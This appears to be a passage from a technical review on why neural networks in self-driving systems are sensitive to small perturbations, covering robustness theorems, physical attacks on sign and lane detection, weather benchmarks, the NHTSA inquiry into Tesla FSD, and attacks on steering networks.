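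Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, imagine a training set in which every picture of a fire truck has a small blue line in one corner and no other picture does. A learner could master this set by looking for the line. It would get every test picture right as long as the fire trucks still had the line, and would fail once someone erased or rotated it. They call such a rule a false structure and conjecture that deep learning generally finds false structures because they are simpler than the real ones and easier to learn.

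Formally, a false structure is a rule that matches the correct labels on the training set but gives a wrong label somewhere else. This definition is very loose, since almost any imperfect classifier that fits its training data satisfies it. It does not require the rule to be simple or sensitive, and it does not measure how often the rule is wrong. Thesing and colleagues accept that mathematics alone cannot prove their conjecture, and compare it to a postulate in physics that rests on accumulated experiments.

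NVIDIA's networks learned to steer by simulator distortions that were absent on the road, which makes the distortions a close parallel to the blue line. The fragile features of Ilyas and colleagues differ in that they remain useful on new photographs, so ordinary testing does not reveal them.

### A theorem about networks of fixed size

In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that for certain problems an accurate network of any fixed size must be unstable. In their setting, a function f assigns the label 0 or 1 to each point with d ≥ 2 coordinates, all between 0 and 1. A ReLU network whose hidden layers contain N₁, N₂, …, N_{L−1} units has to reproduce f, and P is the product (N₁+1)(N₂+1)…(N_{L−1}+1).

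Their Theorem 2.2 states that there are a constant C and infinitely many functions f with the following property. For each of these functions and every perturbation limit ε > 0, there are probability distributions from which to draw r training points and s validation points. Choose any network size, any number q and any failure probability ρ. If

r + s ≥ C · max{ρ⁻³, (qP)^(3/2)}

then three statements hold together with probability greater than 1 − ρ:

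- Some network φ of the chosen size minimises the training cost and labels all r + s points correctly.
- For every network φ̂ of the chosen size, including φ, a single perturbation η with ‖η‖ < ε defeats it on at least q of the points x, in the sense that |φ̂(x+η) − f(x+η)| ≥ 1/2. The perturbation changes at most two coordinates.
- A network ψ of different dimensions agrees with f at every data point and everywhere within a distance of (C·max(r,s)/ρ)⁻⁴ of it.

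The functions behind the theorem show where the instability comes from. One depends only on the first coordinate. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into bands with edges at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the label alternates from band to band. The data points lie in successive bands, and every point labelled 1 also has a tiny nonzero second coordinate that marks its label.

A small network can label all the points correctly by checking for the tag and ignoring the bands, but an attacker can defeat it by erasing the tag. The points then lie on one straight line with alternating labels. A network of fixed size can switch its answer only a limited number of times along a line, so with enough points it must get some of them wrong. The theorem fixes ε before the distribution, so however small the attacker's limit is, the tag can be smaller. A stable network has to follow the bands, and more data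 points mean more bands, so the network has to grow with the data. Bastounis and colleagues equate the tag with the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs.

They conclude that no training method, including adversarial training, can cure the instability while the network's size stays fixed. For their functions, this follows from the theorem, because its second statement covers every network of the chosen size. But these functions are artificial. They alternate between two answers in endlessly narrowing bands, and nothing suggests that the correct reading of a road scene does the same.

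The data requirement also grows very quickly with the size of the network. For three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 10 units, P is 56,661, so guaranteeing even one vulnerable point takes about 13.5 million × C data points. Each further layer of 100 units multiplies that number by about 1,000. A convolutional layer counts as one unit for every value it outputs, often thousands. For a driving network, the theorem may therefore require far more data than engineers could collect, although its statement does not specify C.

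When the theorem applies, it guarantees only that at least q points are vulnerable. The required amount of data grows as q^(3/2), so eight times as much data guarantees four times as many vulnerable points, and the guaranteed share halves. The true share could be much larger, but the theorem doesn't estimate it.

In a car, the stable network ψ may also be no better than an unstable one, because its guaranteed radius can be tiny. The radius shrinks as the fourth power of the sample size, so doubling the data divides it by 16. If C were 1, a thousand training points and a ρ of 0.1 would give a radius of 10⁻¹⁶, whereas one grey level is about 0.004 on the same scale. The contrast with smaller networks still holds mathematically, because ε can be smaller than this radius.

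A second theorem in the paper shows that any randomised training algorithm that works with rounded numbers fails on some training sets with a probability as close to one half as desired, even though a network that fits them exists. The theorem is about fitting the training points, so it does not show that stable networks are impossible to compute.

### Smooth fits need many weights

A network that is too small for its data may also have to be steep in order to fit noise in the training answers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, turned this idea into a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of weights. The answers contain noise with variance σ². If the network's mean squared error on the training set is below σ² by a margin ε, then with high probability

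Lip(f) ≥ constant × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. To keep the Lipschitz constant near 1, the network needs about nd weights, which is d times as many as it typically needs just to fit the data.

The proof works by counting functions. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average value on nearly all inputs. One such function, chosen without seeing the data, is therefore very unlikely to match a long list of random answers. If the answers are +1 and −1, its chance of fitting all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

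Suppose a network with DAVE-2's 250,000 weights has to fit 292,000 images of 39,600 numbers each. Then

√(292,000 × 39,600 / 250,000) ≈ 215

In the theorem, outputs lie between −1 and 1 and an image has a size of about 1. At a slope of 215, changing the image by 1% of its size would move the output across its entire range, although the slope might stay that steep only over a much smaller change. Reducing the slope to 1 would take about 11.6 billion weights.

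The figure of 215 illustrates how the limit scales and is not a prediction for a real car. If σ were 0.1 and ε were 0.005, the factor ε/σ would reduce it to about 11, before accounting for the unknown constant and the logarithms. For networks with many layers, the general form of the limit also divides by the square root of the depth, although Bubeck and Sellke show that limiting the size of the weights nearly removes that reduction.

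It is also doubtful that the theorem applies to this example. A network usually needs at least n weights to fit n noisy answers, and this one has fewer weights than images. Its error may therefore never fall below the noise level, in which case the theorem sets no limit on its smoothness. A network with 100 million weights could fit the noise, but the same formula then gives about 11 instead of 215.

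Noise is a reasonable assumption for steering, since two people driving the same road will turn the wheel slightly differently. Isoperimetry is harder to accept for camera images. It implies that average brightness, a smooth function of the pixels, hardly varies between images, yet brightness changes greatly between noon and midnight. The theorem still allows a mixture of several groups of images, such as day and night scenes, if each group satisfies isoperimetry and there are not too many groups.

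Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, so images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that d can be replaced by an effective dimension, and cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. Using 40 in the example reduces 215 to about 7. They warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because images confined to a small range can behave as if they had more dimensions.

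The limit is much weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general data, a smooth fit may need only a number of weights proportional to n, rather than nd. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), one of the limits that hold for any bounded data grows only as n^(1/d). For 292,000 images with 39,600 values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.0003, so this limit rules out almost nothing.

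Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on handwritten digits. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% once networks reached roughly 200,000 weights, and it kept rising up to about 3 million. The law suggests that a robust network needs between 1 and 10 million weights. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images, whereas the theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant.

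Size is at best a necessary condition for smoothness. A network with nd weights can be smooth, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce a smooth one. The theorem also does not rule out smooth small networks if training stops before they start to fit the noise. Consistent with this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that continuing to train after the training error had reached its minimum slightly improved accuracy on new images but made the networks much more vulnerable.

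### Where the explanations conflict

Researchers disagree most clearly about whether the data or the network causes the sensitivity. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the network does. Their good evidence is that enlarging the images made networks more vulnerable, even though it added no new patterns to the data. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the data does, and their relabelling results are equally hard to explain any other way. A second network learned from the perturbations to recognise ordinary photographs, which it could not have done if they only exploited the way a network adds up its inputs. The two findings are compatible if fragile features lead training to use many weak patterns and the summing of inputs determines how much damage an attacker can do with them. Both happen in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

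The theorems reach different conclusions about whether larger networks would help because they assume different data. In that artificial problem, no classifier of any size is both highly accurate and robust, but a large enough network can be both in the problems that Bastounis and colleagues and Bubeck and Sellke study. Experiments have to show which kind of data real images resemble.

The classification results give some support to both explanations. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy improved as networks and training sets grew, which favours the theorems about size. But in Bunzel's comparison, robust ImageNet models were less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of similar design, as expected if accuracy trades off against robustness. The gap could also arise because the robust networks are still too small.

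*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes fragile features from adversarial bugs, which suggests that no single cause accounts for every failure. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that theorists have extended the law of Bubeck and Sellke from squared error to a broad family of training errors, including common ones for classification. The law now covers more networks, but the extension is a mathematical result and does not show that real images satisfy the assumptions.

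### Which explanations apply to steering

The additive argument is the easiest to apply to a steering network, because it concerns a sum of inputs and does not depend on labels. Bubeck and Sellke's law also fits well, since they proved it for networks that, like DAVE-2, output a number and are trained on squared error. Doubts about the law concern camera images and the size of the network rather than the type of output.

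To apply the feature explanation to steering, we can define a feature as useful if it tends to rise and fall with the correct steering angle, and non-robust if a small perturbation destroys that relationship. Ilyas and colleagues ran their relabelling experiment only on classifiers. Researchers could run a direct equivalent for steering by perturbing road images until one network outputs a chosen angle, training a second network on those images and angles, and testing it on ordinary roads. The simulator distortions at NVIDIA show that steering networks do pick up cues invisible to people, but not that such cues are common in ordinary road images.

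The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues applies least well to steering, because it depends on a correct answer that jumps between 0 and 1, and the correct steering angle usually changes gradually along a road. The angle can jump where a car could pass an obstacle on either side, but the proof needs more and more jumps as the network grows, so a few such places are not enough. A steering network could still learn a tag that makes a hard problem look easy, since that does not depend on jumps.

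For continuous outputs there is a further cause of sensitivity, which Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, identified in networks that reconstruct medical scans. A scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so two clearly different images x and x′ can produce nearly identical measurements Ax and Ax′. A network that reconstructs both correctly must turn a tiny difference in its input into a large difference in its output. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least

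‖x − x′‖ / ‖Ax − Ax′‖

which can be enormous. Here, accuracy on both images directly forces sensitivity, whatever the network's design.

Random noise can damage the output of these networks. Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 random noise patterns and kept the one that distorted a reconstructed scan most, which produced a false dark area in the image. They repeated the test with 20 patterns and with a single one. In the digit experiments of 2013, by contrast, random noise did little harm. Choosing the worst of 100 patterns overstates the typical damage, but a camera that records 30 frames a second captures 100 frames, each with its own random noise, in a little over three seconds.

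A perception module that estimates distance from a single camera faces a similar problem. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 18 pixels wide at 100 metres and about 17.1 pixels wide at 105 metres. To get both distances right, a network that relies on apparent width must change its estimate by five metres when the width changes by less than one pixel, so noise or blur at the car's edges could shift the estimate by a similar amount. Steering is less prone to this problem, because nearly identical views of the road usually require nearly the same steering angle.

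## Perception modules: signs, lanes, objects and point clouds

Most perception modules have to find things as well as measure them, which gives them more ways to fail than a network that outputs one number. A sign classifier only labels a picture cropped to a single sign, while a detector has to determine how many signs, cars or pedestrians are in the whole road scene, what each one is and where it is.

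### Missed, invented, displaced and flickering objects

A typical camera detector proposes many candidate boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and discards every box that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a car whose score drops from 0.52 to 0.48 disappears from the output, and the planner receives neither the box nor its score. An equally small increase can make the detector report a shadow as a car, and the vehicle may brake for it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed objects but adds false detections, so engineers cannot eliminate both by adjusting it.

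A displaced object still has a box, but the box is in the wrong place. Tests often forgive such errors. They typically divide the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and count the detection as correct if the ratio reaches some limit. For two identical boxes seen from above, one of them shifted sideways by s, the ratio is

(w − s) / (w + s)

where w is the width of the box. If the limit is 0.5, a detector can place a car 1.8 metres wide 0.6 metres too far to one side and still get full credit. An error of that size could hide the fact that a neighbouring car has begun to cross the line.

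Flickering is visible only across successive frames. The detector may miss an object for one frame and then detect it again, or the object's box may jump. Other software often estimates an object's speed from its successive positions, so at 20 frames a second, a jump of half a metre between frames looks like a speed of 10 metres per second. Most driving software therefore includes a tracker, which smooths the positions and keeps an object in memory briefly after the detector loses it.

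A tracker tolerates scattered errors well. If a detector misses a car in 10% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it for a full second at 20 frames per second is 0.1²⁰, which is practically zero. But in fog, the cause of one miss is still there in the next frame, so misses come in long runs and the tracker eventually drops the car.

### Stickers on road signs

The best-known attack on a driving network put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), the target classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. The classifier took the stop sign for a speed limit sign, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

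The target was a classifier, which did not have to find the sign in the scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported within months that the leading detectors of the time were not fooled by the same stickers. Researchers then designed attacks against detectors, and some tried them on real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

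A broader test gave a much lower success rate. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 with built-in sign recognition. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but named five candidates, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both.

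The team tested three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including a 2018 version of the stickers designed for detectors. They built each attack against two publicly available networks because they had no access to the cars' own software. This gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. They ran three drives for each combination on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack counted as a success if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

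All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The attacks failed completely in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three runs of the other two, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks the attacks were not built on. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations. The two successful combinations both hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs.

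Three runs are too few to judge any one combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one test in sixteen. But the attacks failed in 84 of 90 runs overall, so they rarely carry over to the cars tested. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is high because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

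### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker typically drops a hidden object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

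With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed throughout the approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to store it. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that does not exist needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues put this into two formulas. Suppose the car can detect the sign from a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise what it detects. It then has m = d/(vt) chances to memorise the sign. If the approach is divided into n equal stretches and the attack works in a share fᵢ of the frames in stretch i, then

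P(sign stays hidden) = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

P(false sign appears) = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the stretches. An attack that works in half the frames everywhere, against a car with five chances, has a 3% probability of hiding a sign and a 97% probability of inventing one.

The next table shows the first formula applied to measurements of printed stop signs, taken outdoors at up to 30 metres. The results are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorising times of up to one second.

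| Hiding attack, by year of publication | Network it was built on: average over frames | Same network: with sign memory | Six other networks: average over frames | Six other networks: with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Averaging over frames hid a weakness in the 2018 stickers. On the network they were built for, they concealed the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car with memory would almost certainly have stored the sign at that closer range. On the other networks, the stickers were less effective on average, but their effect varied less as the car approached. This probably helps explain why they score better on those networks once memory is included.

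The formulas multiply the success rates as if each stretch were independent. But the conditions that make an attack work at 20 metres, such as the light or print quality, may also help it at 10 metres, so the true chance of hiding a sign could be higher.

Sign memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks in the car park. All six attack combinations failed against one car that had no sign memory, while the only car the attacks fooled did have it. For stop signs, these results are the opposite of what memory would predict, although two cars are too few to establish a pattern. A simpler explanation is that a perturbation built for one network often does not work on another, as Szegedy and colleagues had already found with handwritten digits.

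The slow test speed probably also made hiding harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than four seconds at 30. If memorising takes one second, then by the formula, even on the network they were built for, the 2018 stickers would have a 15% chance of staying effective over the last 30 metres at 30 miles per hour and about a one in 80,000 chance at 5. Faster driving could therefore raise the success rate on some of the cars, unless blur or vibration spoils the attack.

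The low success rate on real cars applies only to hiding signs. Wang and colleagues did not try to make their four cars display false signs, but their formula suggests that this would be easier. The memory that helps a car avoid missing a sign also makes false signs last longer. For the 2019 work, which includes both kinds of attack, they calculated that false signs would appear 87.6% of the time on the network under attack and 64.2% on other networks.

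### Dirt on the road

Lane detection fails differently from sign recognition because there is nearly always a lane to report. The usual error is to report the lane as shifted or bent. A small error of this kind may not trigger an alarm because the output still looks like a lane.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) examined automated lane centring, a driver-assistance feature that steers a car toward the middle of its lane. The attack used a printed patch on the road with a pattern resembling dirt. Where the patch covered lane lines, the team reproduced them exactly, and they kept the rest of the pattern darker than the lines. A person would therefore see the same lane with or without the patch, so the correct output does not change and the patch counts as a perturbation. This is a stricter test than altering the lane markings, which could change the correct output.

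As with steering, even a small error in lane detection matters if it lasts. A fixed patch can keep pushing the output in the same direction while the car drives over it, unlike camera noise, which changes from frame to frame. Whether the error lasts long enough depends on how the view of the patch changes as the car starts to move sideways.

The paper also cites several sources that list roads with dirty patches among the scenarios that lane-centring systems do not handle. It treats this as an advantage for the attacker, because a failure there would seem ordinary. It also suggests that real dirt can cause problems without an attacker, although natural dirt is unlikely to be as harmful as a pattern chosen to mislead the network.

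### Objects in bad weather

Tests of how weather and sensor faults affect object detectors followed the model of ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs that Hendrycks and Dietterich built to test classifiers. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) added simulated corruptions to three image collections, including the street scenes of Cityscapes. A broad range of detectors performed far worse on the corrupted images. The paper also found that detectors with better results on the simulated corruptions improved on real rain, snow and fog. This result supports later benchmarks, which also rely heavily on simulation.

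The same study found that detectors with higher scores on clean images also scored higher on corrupted ones. As with classifiers, this may only mean that they started from a higher score, not that bad weather lowered their scores less.

A planner needs positions in metres rather than boxes on an image, so research has moved to 3D detection, in which the network estimates each object's location, size and orientation. A network that uses camera images has to infer depth from cues such as apparent size, whereas LiDAR measures distance directly. LiDAR outputs a point cloud, a list of the points in space where its laser pulses were reflected.

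Snowflakes add points in mid-air to a point cloud, surfaces that reflect too little light leave points missing, and sensor noise moves points. When the number of points changes, researchers cannot measure the perturbation by subtracting one input from the other, as they do with images. Before they can calculate a Lipschitz constant, they have to choose a measure of distance between two sets of points, and the result depends on that choice.

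Distant objects are especially vulnerable to losing points because few land on them. Suppose a LiDAR takes a measurement every 0.2 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high receives about 40 points at 50 metres but about 10 at 100 metres. Losing five points would hardly affect the outline of the nearer car but would remove half the points on the farther one.

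Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, simulated the physical effects of 25 corruptions, including rain, snow and sensor noise. They applied each at six levels of severity to 7,481 scenes and ran eight leading detectors on the resulting 1,122,150 test examples. They conclude that such detectors can still make errors under corruptions that are common on real roads. They also tested methods that remove noise from the point cloud before detection. In principle, a filter that deletes isolated points to clear away snow may also delete the few points that belong to a distant car.

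Later collections cover more sensors and tasks. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a benchmark with 27 common corruptions for 3D detection, and Ithaca365, a collection of driving data recorded in real rain and snow. According to *MultiCorrupt* (2024), Robo3D covers LiDAR-only networks, including those that label every point in the cloud instead of drawing boxes. *MultiCorrupt* tests networks that combine LiDAR with cameras by applying weather and other corruptions, at several severities, to the widely used nuScenes driving dataset.

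An average score on these collections is only a rough guide to danger. If a detector misses one car in ten, the score may be the same whether the missed cars are parked at the edge of the scene or directly ahead. The duration of a failure also matters, but a benchmark built from separate scenes cannot distinguish a car the detector misses briefly from one it misses for three seconds.

### Whether a second sensor helps

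Combining sensors can help because different conditions affect them. Low sun can wash out a camera image, while a LiDAR supplies its own light. Suppose that in glare a camera misses the car ahead in 20% of frames and a LiDAR misses it in 5%. If the misses are independent and the software accepts any object that either sensor reports, the combined system misses the car in 1% of frames.

This rule also accepts every false detection from either sensor. If the software instead requires both sensors to detect an object, false detections become rare, but misses rise to 24%, which is worse than with the camera alone. Many systems use neither rule and train one network on both inputs. Such a network may learn to rely mostly on whichever sensor was usually better in the training data, and then fail when that sensor degrades.

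Bad weather may also impair both sensors at once, since fog and snow scatter laser light as well as blocking the camera's view. A second sensor should therefore help most when a condition impairs only one of them, as glare often does. Combining sensors can cause new failures too. If the camera and LiDAR are misaligned by half a degree, their estimates of the position of an object 50 metres away differ by about 0.44 metres.

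### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

An investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system that requires a driver's supervision, provides evidence from public roads. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) estimated that the evaluation covered 2,410,002 vehicles. In one of the crashes, a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints.com article.

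On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002). The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

In its 2024 document, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. In its 2026 document, it narrowed the problem to the software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this degradation detection system in 2021, when it began phasing out radar.

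In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, and its analysis indicated that the new version might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that some crashes may have gone unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

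These documents show that missed objects and undetected poor visibility have accompanied real crashes, but not that the network was sensitive in the sense used here. If glare turns part of an image completely white, the image is the same whether or not there is a car in that area, so any network must give the same answer in both cases. The fault then lies with the camera or with the decision to rely on it alone. If the car is still visible in a hazy image and the network misses it, sensitivity is a plausible cause. NHTSA has not distinguished between these possibilities in its published documents.

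Recorded video could help to distinguish a blinded camera from a network that missed a visible vehicle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, requested footage of each crash, both plain and with the software's annotations. If people can see the vehicle ahead in the plain footage but the annotated version shows no detection, a blinded camera is a less likely explanation. The comparison would not be conclusive, since stored video may differ from the image the network received.

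When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it noted Tesla's claim that its "direct photon-counting" feature removes the effect of glare. If the feature works as claimed on existing cameras, at least some of the missing information had reached the sensor and was lost in later processing. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the feature and test results. It has also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

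A white or hazy camera image may contain no trace of the car ahead, but it does contain evidence that visibility is poor. A failure by the degradation detection system is therefore harder to excuse than a failure by the object detector. The system could still react too late if glare appears suddenly as the car rounds a bend, so NHTSA asked how long the software takes to recognise each condition and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

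The degradation detector's threshold involves the same tradeoff as an object detector's. A low threshold causes false alarms that slow the car unnecessarily, while a high one misses poor visibility. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had caused the software to miss more real cases. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

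Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles would require knowing how far those vehicles drove with FSD engaged and how often visibility was poor. NHTSA requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would supply the first of these.

The inquiry had not found a defect by the summer of 2026, and NHTSA's July letter still referred to an "alleged defect". An engineering analysis can be the basis for a recall, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, photon counting and false braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after another Tesla crash on 13 October 2026, still described the visibility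 inquiry as under way.

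## End-to-end controllers: steering and path planning

A steering network outputs a continuous value instead of a class label, so any test of its robustness needs a limit on how far the output can move before the change counts as harmful. That limit depends on the vehicle rather than the network. *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attack that lowers the steering output from 1.00 to 0.99 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Wu and colleagues would normally consider that attack a failure because the car may not behave noticeably differently.

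### How large an error matters

In the simplest model of a turning car, a steady error of δ radians in the angle of the front wheels moves the car sideways by about

D²δ / (2L)

where D is the distance the car travels while the error lasts and L is the distance between its axles. With L at 3 metres and the 0.668 metres of room in the simulated lane of Ghalan and colleagues, the formula reproduces their limit of 0.84 degrees for an error lasting 1.85 seconds at 20 miles per hour. At 60 miles per hour, 0.09 degrees is enough to use up the room in the same time. But if the error lasts only half a second at 20 miles per hour, the car can tolerate about 11 degrees.

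The formula leaves out any correction the network makes as the car drifts, but it shows why no single angle works as the tolerance for every test.

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) first treats steering as classification. The researchers labelled 33,608 road images from a contest run by Udacity, an online education company, as "left", "straight" or "right". The threshold between straight and turning was about 3.75 degrees, after undoing the dataset's scaling. In an example from a second network, which outputs an angle, their attack moved the steering from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, where negative means left. That shift changes the label from "left" to "straight" with a threshold of 3.75 degrees, but not with a threshold of 2 or 5 degrees, so whether the attack succeeds depends on the threshold.

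Ratios can also mislead, because a small error can grow many times over and still be small. Across 100 images, the attack multiplied the squared steering error by 69 in the worst case and by 2.43 at the median. Multiplying the squared error by 69 multiplies the error itself by about 8, so an initial error of 0.1 degrees would still be under one degree.

Wu and colleagues use a different criterion, which requires an attack to move the steering further than random noise of equal strength. This is very easy to meet because noise barely moves the steering. In one of their tests, noise shifted the output by 0.002 on average, so even the drop from 1.00 to 0.99 would qualify.

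The same difficulty arises when the car is moving. Boloor and colleagues ran their search for harmful painted lines in the CARLA driving simulator, using three measures of how much a pattern disturbed the car. The table gives the share of 600 runs in which the car entered the opposite lane or hit something.

| What the search maximised | Left turn: opposite lane | Left turn: collision | Right turn: opposite lane | Right turn: collision |
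|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles | 81.8% | 0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Distance from the normal path | 35.4% | 0% | 40.2% | 24.0% |
| Absolute change in steering | 99.8% | 0% | 100% | 95.2% |

With the last measure, the attack on left turns succeeded 99.8% of the time if entering the opposite lane counts as success, and never if only a collision counts. On right turns, changing the measure raised the collision rate tenfold, although the network and the road stayed the same. The sum of steering angles worked badly partly because the network sometimes steered back after leaving its path. The left and right angles then cancelled, so a run with a serious error could have about the same total as a normal one.

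In a further test, Boloor and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car took the wrong turn at a junction without a collision or lane violation. Success rates ranged from 0 to 25.9%, depending on the turn. All these figures come from searches that favoured harmful patterns, so they do not estimate the danger from a random skid mark.

### Experiments on steering networks

Two early testing tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, altered road images by, for example, changing the lighting, blocking out patches, or adding rain and fog. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) classes both as offline tests. Deng and colleagues (2020) compared attacks and defences on simple steering networks, also offline. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison counted an attack as successful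 if it changed the steering by more than a threshold, whether or not the change would have led to a traffic violation.

Chernikova and colleagues attacked two of the networks that sorted images into left, straight and right. Every attack on the smaller one produced the chosen wrong label, with a total image change of at most 0.82. Spread evenly over the image, that is about one grey level per colour value. The second network, modelled on DAVE-2, needed changes of up to 121, and the team suggested that its greater complexity made it more robust. But on the 0-to-1 pixel scale they describe, a change of 121 spread the same way would alter each value by more than half its full range, yet they report that the altered images looked very similar to the originals. The two figures may be on different scales, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the second network was more robust.

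Wu and colleagues measured sensitivity more clearly. They trained a version of DAVE-2 in a simulator and altered its camera images while it drove, with full knowledge of the network's weights. One attack calculated a new perturbation for each frame, and the other added a single fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every frame. The table gives the average change in steering at different strengths. For the noise and the frame-by-frame attack, strength is the amount by which each pixel value was raised or lowered. For the universal perturbation, it is the most the pattern could change a pixel value.

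| Strength | Random noise | Universal pattern | New perturbation for each frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0373 | 0.1448 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.1109 | 0.4779 |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.1275 | 2.4469 |

At a strength of 1, the frame-by-frame attack moved the steering about 240 times as far as noise did. This is roughly the size of ratio expected from the additive argument, which gives about 390 for a linear model with bell-curve weights and this network's 153,600 input values. The network is not linear, however. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 1 increased the effect of noise tenfold but that of the attack only 3.3 times, so the attack moved the steering most per unit of strength when it was weakest.

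The frame-by-frame attack drove the simulated car off the road within seconds, while the universal pattern mainly made sharp corners hard to take. The pattern's effect stopped growing beyond a strength of about 2, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to work across images. A stronger pattern raised the steering output on some images and lowered it on others.

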